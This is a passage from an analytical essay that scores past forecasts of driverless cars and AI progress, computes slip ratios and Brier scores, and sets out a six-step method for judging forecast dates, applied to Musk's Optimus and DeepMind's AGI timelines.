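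Steady progress can look like a stall to outsiders. In the example of ten yearly halvings, a sceptic who counted driverless rides would see none for nine years, although the cars improved at the same rate every year. Neither that sceptic nor an enthusiast who had seen the demonstration could tell from this progress when the cars would be ready.

Once a service works, growth can also be much faster than its early years suggest. Waymo needed more than two years of public service to report its first million driverless miles. At that pace, 275 million would have taken over 500 years, but Waymo got there in about three and a half more. Each new car runs software that already exists, so the later miles were far easier to add than the first. (Growth can slow again, as Waymo's rides did in 2026.)

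Brooks missed a similar case outside robotics. SpaceX launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times in the rocket's first eight years. By January 2026 the total was 582, after eight years of growth at 38% a year. Brooks had made no forecast about Falcon 9, so this isn't a scored miss, but he writes that he "certainly did not foresee this volume of launches". SpaceX itself was the customer for about half the launches. A company that supplies its own demand has one fewer condition to wait for. Waymo likewise runs its own taxis, so it didn't need to persuade a carmaker to sell its system to the public.

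Sceptics also tended to assume that a car had to handle every failure alone. After five halvings, the car still fails 31 times per million miles. If it stops safely in 30 of those cases and asks a remote worker for advice, only one failure per million miles could still hurt somebody, and the company can open its service after five halvings instead of ten. Brooks's stricter definition still requires the other five.

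## Using the record to judge forecasts of AI capability

Pushing back every expert's forecast date, as the record of driverless cars suggests doing, would often have worked badly for other kinds of AI in 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and concluded that nearly everybody had expected too little progress.

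### Who was too slow

Todd found that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in tournaments on world affairs, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The main exception was the heads of AI companies, whom Todd considers only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

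That is a slip ratio (time taken divided by time allowed) of 1 to 3, which overlaps with the carmakers' median of at least about 2. The leaders' errors look small mostly because their forecasts covered short periods, so even a ratio of 3 meant a delay of only a year. Company heads in both fields therefore tended to predict progress too early. It is unclear why almost everyone else predicted AI progress too late, when the engineers on the Michigan panel predicted most kinds of car too early.

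The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems (seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize). AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution is correct, the slip ratio is about 0.06. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with answers a computer can check, also rose faster than forecast. Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

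Todd traces his errors to two habits. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also misread low test scores by thinking in percentage points. Steady progress tends to multiply low scores, so a step that takes one score from 2% to 4% would take another from 10% to 20%, not 12%.

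The verdict favors Todd, who argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030 and was accused of falling for hype. Other scorers found smaller or mixed errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast of the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were about right on a test of AI research skills and 20 points too low on a test of hacking.

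Some forecasts were also too early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. These figures correspond to slip ratios of roughly 1.1 to 1.5. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among five settled forecasts, including Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site collects the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be the boldest.

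The broad panels of experts and superforecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, while people who followed AI benchmarks closely seem to have made better forecasts.

### The same forecasters, wrong in both directions

The best evidence on the puzzle comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked the same people about several technologies. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have known outcomes.

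Four of these concerned AI. The experts had put the chances of the results AI achieved on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading at 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% respectively, and the superforecasters had put them at 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had considered 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%.

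If each result is treated as a yes-or-no question, the average Brier score (the squared gap between probability and outcome) is 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. The executives on the 2017 list of driverless-car forecasts scored 0.59 on the lenient reading and 0.81 on the strict one, if "will" meant 90%. The superforecasters were thus about as wrong about AI as the carmakers had been about cars, in the opposite direction. (Four questions about one technology are hardly four independent tests, as with the carmakers.)

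The tournament's participants were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), shows a similar split within AI. *Introducing LEAP* describes regular surveys of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, which began in June 2025.

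| Forecasters | Question | Experts' forecast | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% chance | July 2025 | Too late |
| 2022 tournament | Cost of renewable hydrogen in 2024 | $3.50 a kilogram | $7.50 | Too early |
| 2022 tournament | Carbon dioxide captured from air in 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million | Too early |
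| LEAP, 2025 | FrontierMath nearly solved by the end of 2030 | 23% of experts expected it | 94% score in September 2026 | Too late |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Longest software task AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Probably too late |
| LEAP, 2025 | Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 | 7.3% | Around 1% in late 2026 | Probably too early |

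AI almost reached the level experts forecast for December on software tasks while the survey was still open. The forecast was for the length of task AI could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would take. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that this length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Eighteen days later, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes, which meant that more than four fifths of the rise experts expected by December had already happened.

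The optimists on the panel also underestimated the pace of progress. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most bullish quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by 2030. According to Todd, AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Experts forecast that driverless cars would provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the share was 0.27% in late 2024. Waymo's weekly rides have since grown about two and a half times, which would put its share near 0.7% if the total number of US ride-hailing trips has not changed. Tesla and Zoox add a little. Driverless services would need to grow at least sevenfold in about a year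 to reach the experts' forecast.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, forecast a share of 2.2%, assuming it would double every year. He gave more weight than the other panellists to regulation and the work of expanding city by city. The share would now have to more than double by the end of 2027 to reach even his figure.

### Which explanations have evidence behind them?

A good explanation of a wrong forecast has to account for the forecasters' surprise as well as the pace of events. Everybody knew in 2016 that cars were heavy and dangerous, so this can explain why the predicted dates for self-driving cars were wrong only if forecasters gave it too little thought.

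The institute's results support distinguishing forecasts of benchmark scores from forecasts of deployed services, because the same forecasters made both kinds. But the distinction is incomplete, since people also underestimated how fast AI software would find customers. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. A chatbot reaches its users through devices they already own, whereas a robotaxi company has to buy, clean and charge every car. Most forecasters rightly expected AI to have little effect on national output and employment by now. Those effects depend on employers reorganising their work, which takes longer than buying a subscription.

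The evidence is mixed on whether forecasters are too optimistic about hardware. The results on hydrogen and carbon capture suggest that they are, but the energy experts Meng and colleagues studied were too pessimistic about falling costs. Musk's factory dates were far more accurate than his software dates, and software caused most of the delay to driverless cars. Hardware probably slows the spread of robotaxis now, but it doesn't explain why carmakers expected them by 2020.

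Tolerance for error explains that better. Suppose an AI system solves a certain kind of maths problem on only 1% of attempts, and a computer can check each answer. In 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is over 99%. Suppose also that a car handles 99% of junctions correctly. On a trip with 20 junctions, it has an 18% chance of making at least one mistake, and it can't discard the failed attempt. A forecaster who sees an impressive demonstration of each will expect the car too soon and the proof too late. This explanation fits both records, but none of the surveys tests it. A direct test would be to ask the same people when AI will do a given task with 50%, 80% and 99.9% success.

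Judgments of AI experts' forecasts also depend on the years chosen, because no bias in one direction holds across every period. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back after about six years at Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, and judged the researchers' forecasts for 32 milestones "just right" overall. Todd's 18 months fell in a period when AI progress had sped up. Forecasts of driverless taxis from 2016 look terrible, while Waymo's 2024 forecasts of city openings look good.

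The evidence that regulation slows adoption is weaker. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists regulation, technical problems and operational problems as reasons to expect gradual adoption. Cities and states can slow a robotaxi company in a way they can't slow work on a maths proof. But when Arizona allowed driverless cars, only Waymo was ready to carry the public in them.

Investment probably explains part of the difference in pace. Private investment in AI was about $130 billion worldwide in 2024 alone, while GM spent a little over $10 billion on Cruise in total. But forecasters could see this spending, so it explains their surprise only if they underestimated how much it would grow or what it would achieve. The published scores don't separate those errors from others.

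### A procedure for reading a forecast

These results are mixed, so no single correction works for every expert. A reader can still take six steps, in order, to judge a forecast date, which is better than simply accepting or dismissing it.

1. *Name the kind of claim.* It may be anything from a demonstration to widespread use. A record from one kind is weak evidence about another.

2. *Fix the resolution criterion.* LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems shows how much this matters. Mayland noticed that a solution counts only after the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises it, which takes at least two years from publication. He therefore put the chance for 2027 at 2%. AI seems to have produced a solution in 2026, yet his forecast will almost certainly score well, because the institute can't recognise the solution before 2028. Anyone who took the 2% as a forecast of when AI would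 find a proof could have been badly misled.

3. *Split the forecast into capability, reliability, cost, permission and scale.* Then cross out the parts the claim doesn't need. A laboratory result may need only capability, while a national robotaxi service needs all five.

4. *Choose a reference class.* Trying two or three classes shows how much depends on the choice. The current trend also belongs among the starting points. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended it, though many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favoured the program.

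5. *Correct for the speaker's past slip.* The past forecasts should be of the same kind as the new one. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so a good short-term record doesn't show whose long-term view to trust.

6. *Note the speaker's stake.* This comes last because a past slip already includes whatever bias the stake produced, and a second discount would count the bias twice. A stake matters more when the speaker has no record. Even then, it is a poor guide to what someone will say. *Introducing LEAP* compared economists, computer scientists, policy specialists and people in industry, and found significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20.

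The second step needs care even from professionals. The first LEAP report gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what share of panellists would later choose that description of events. That share is not a probability of rapid progress, because an expert would have answered 23% whether they were certain or barely confident of that figure. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed this out.

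A precise question can also measure something other than what its readers care about. Good Judgment Open asked in how many US metropolitan areas Tesla would operate a commercial ride-hailing service with Tesla "autonomous vehicles" at the end of 2025. The crowd gave 57% to "2 or 3", the correct answer. Tesla had no driverless service until January 2026, so the answer must have counted cars with an employee inside.

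### Musk's date for Optimus

On 3 December 2026 Musk said that a useful Optimus, made at scale, should arrive around the fourth quarter of 2027. Since the forecast covers both usefulness and scale, a demonstration won't settle it. A fair criterion, suggested earlier, is that several thousand robots are working without remote operators by the end of 2027.

Permission hardly matters while the robots work in Tesla's own factories, and Tesla can afford to lose money on the first few thousand. The remaining requirements are capability, reliability and scale. Production has begun, and Musk's forecasts about manufacturing have been fairly accurate. It is much less certain that the robot's hands and software can do a full shift of useful work. Tesla needs all three, so the date depends on whichever takes longest.

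Musk allowed just under 13 months. Multiplying that by past slip ratios gives a wide range of dates.

| Past forecasts used | Slip ratio | Implied date for Optimus |
|---|---|---|
| First Optimus prototype | 0.8 | October 2027 |
| None, taking Musk at his word | 1 | December 2027 |
| Carmakers on the 2017 list, median | At least about 2 | January 2029 or later |
| Start of Optimus production | 2.6 | September 2029 |
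| Musk on Tesla's cars, median | At least about 4 | March 2031 or later |

The correction can also use the length of a past delay instead of a ratio. Optimus production started about 2.8 years after the date Musk had hoped for. Adding that delay to the end of 2027 gives October 2030, a year later than the date given by the ratio from the same forecast.

These numbers rest on only twelve of Musk's forecasts, ten scored ones about cars and two Optimus dates that have since come true, early or late. If the new forecast comes from the same distribution, its ratio has an 11 in 13 chance, or about 85%, of falling between the lowest and highest of the twelve. The lowest is about 0.8 and the highest at least 13, so the 85% range for Optimus runs from October 2027 to at least December 2040. The median ratio is also uncertain, with a 96% range from about 1 to at least 8. The forecasts aren't independent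 either, since most concern one company's driving software.

Narrowing the range further requires judgement. Two of the twelve forecasts came true on time, one for a prototype and one for a Cybercab in production. Both required only that something be built, and "useful" is a harder condition to meet. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts for the coming year, scored full hits on 33 of 69, so even well-informed people are right only about half the time a year ahead. A 10% to 20% chance for Musk's date seems reasonable, with 2029 or 2030 more likely. His dates since late 2024 have been more accurate, which is a reason not to go lower.

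He has a stake in this forecast. Optimus earns no revenue yet, so any value investors give it in Tesla's share price depends on forecasts like this one.

### Two dates for general AI

Two founders of Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, have forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. A month earlier, Demis Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal Magazine that he expected AGI in two to three years, which 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) interprets as 2028 or 2029.

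Legg and Hassabis both forecast a capability, so a single system in a laboratory could fulfil either forecast. Legg gave a probability, so his forecast will be easy to score once people agree on the outcome. His Brier score will be 0.12 if Minimal AGI arrives in time and 0.42 if it doesn't. Hassabis gave no probability, so his forecast can only be scored as right or wrong, and a charitable scorer would wait until October 2029 to judge it.

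Agreeing on whether AGI has arrived will be the hard part. "Minimal AGI" suggests a lower bar than "AGI", so the two men may not disagree at all. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that by AGI Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Hassabis also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. This test is specific, but a system could pass it and still be poor at planning a week's work, or fail because too little text survives from before 1911 to train it well.

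LEAP's definition is stricter in a different way, requiring a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and expected it in 2050 if it came at all. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Some of the gap of more than 20 years between the panel and DeepMind comes from the definitions, because the panel's includes cost and nearly every aspect of reliability, but the rest is real disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders have warned of.

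The adjusted date then depends mostly on the reference class. Applying the ratios of 1.1 to 1.5 from the *AI 2027* scenario's predictions turns Hassabis's two to three years into 2.2 to 4.5, which gives a date between about the end of 2028 and spring 2031. The carmakers' ratio of 2 gives 2030 to 2032, and Musk's ratio of 4 gives 2034 to 2038.

There are good reasons to doubt that the ratios from cars apply here. A capability forecast can come true without permits, depots or a fleet, while lacking any of these could hold back a driverless service. A laboratory can also let a system try a problem many times and keep the best result.

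AI also now speeds up the research that produces better AI, whereas a robotaxi doesn't help design its successor. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If research runs at double speed, four years of work at the old pace takes two, so a slip ratio of 2 measured at the old pace would cancel out. That holds only if Hassabis hadn't already allowed for the acceleration, and he may well have.

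His dates for AGI have also moved earlier, which is unusual. In August 2025 he spoke of "maybe in the next five to 10 years", or 2030 to 2035. *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026) gives his more recent range as three to five years. McKinsey's respondents kept robotaxis about the same distance away for years, while Hassabis has brought his date forward by much more than the time that passed. We would expect this from someone who sees faster progress than he had planned for. It doesn't show that the new date is right, because people can overreact to good news, and his shorter forecasts for AGI haven't come due.

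In September 2026, Google DeepMind launched an institute on what should follow AGI, which it considers close (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The company benefits if people think its product is about to become far more valuable, which is a reason to insist that it give a clear criterion for AGI. Without one, it would be free to decide when it had succeeded.

### Would this caution have failed on language models?

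Anyone who ignored every insider's date would have been badly wrong about language models. At the start of 2025, Hassabis said that DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. The panel's median estimate was about a 20% chance that AI would help solve one by 2030. Mayland recalls having to decide whether Hassabis was "a serious person", and thinks other panellists gave his remark too little weight. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, and a solution by any company counts, Hassabis's slip ratio was about 1.1.

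But correcting a date is very different from ignoring it. Doubling Hassabis's year and a half would have given early 2028, more than a year too late but far closer than the surveyed researchers' 2054. Doubling the six-month promises of AI company leaders gives a year, in the middle of Todd's range. The correction fails when the ratio comes from a different kind of claim. Applying Musk's ratio of 4 to the same six months gives two years, longer than such promises usually took.

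The insiders' good record on language models comes mostly from forecasts of what a system can do. They have also made forecasts that depend on employers, costs and whole industries. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. Neither forecast can be checked yet. The record of robotaxi forecasts is a much better guide to forecasts like these than to forecasts of test scores, because replacing accountants requires software that is reliable, affordable and acceptable to clients, and thousands of offices would have to make the change.

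The same correction applies to forecasters who expect progress too late. In spring 2026, the superforecasters' median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, the experts' was 2030 and the public's was 2037. Most of the growth that all three groups expected by December had just occurred within three weeks. A reader should therefore assume earlier dates for software than these groups gave, although Musk's date for robots should still be moved later.
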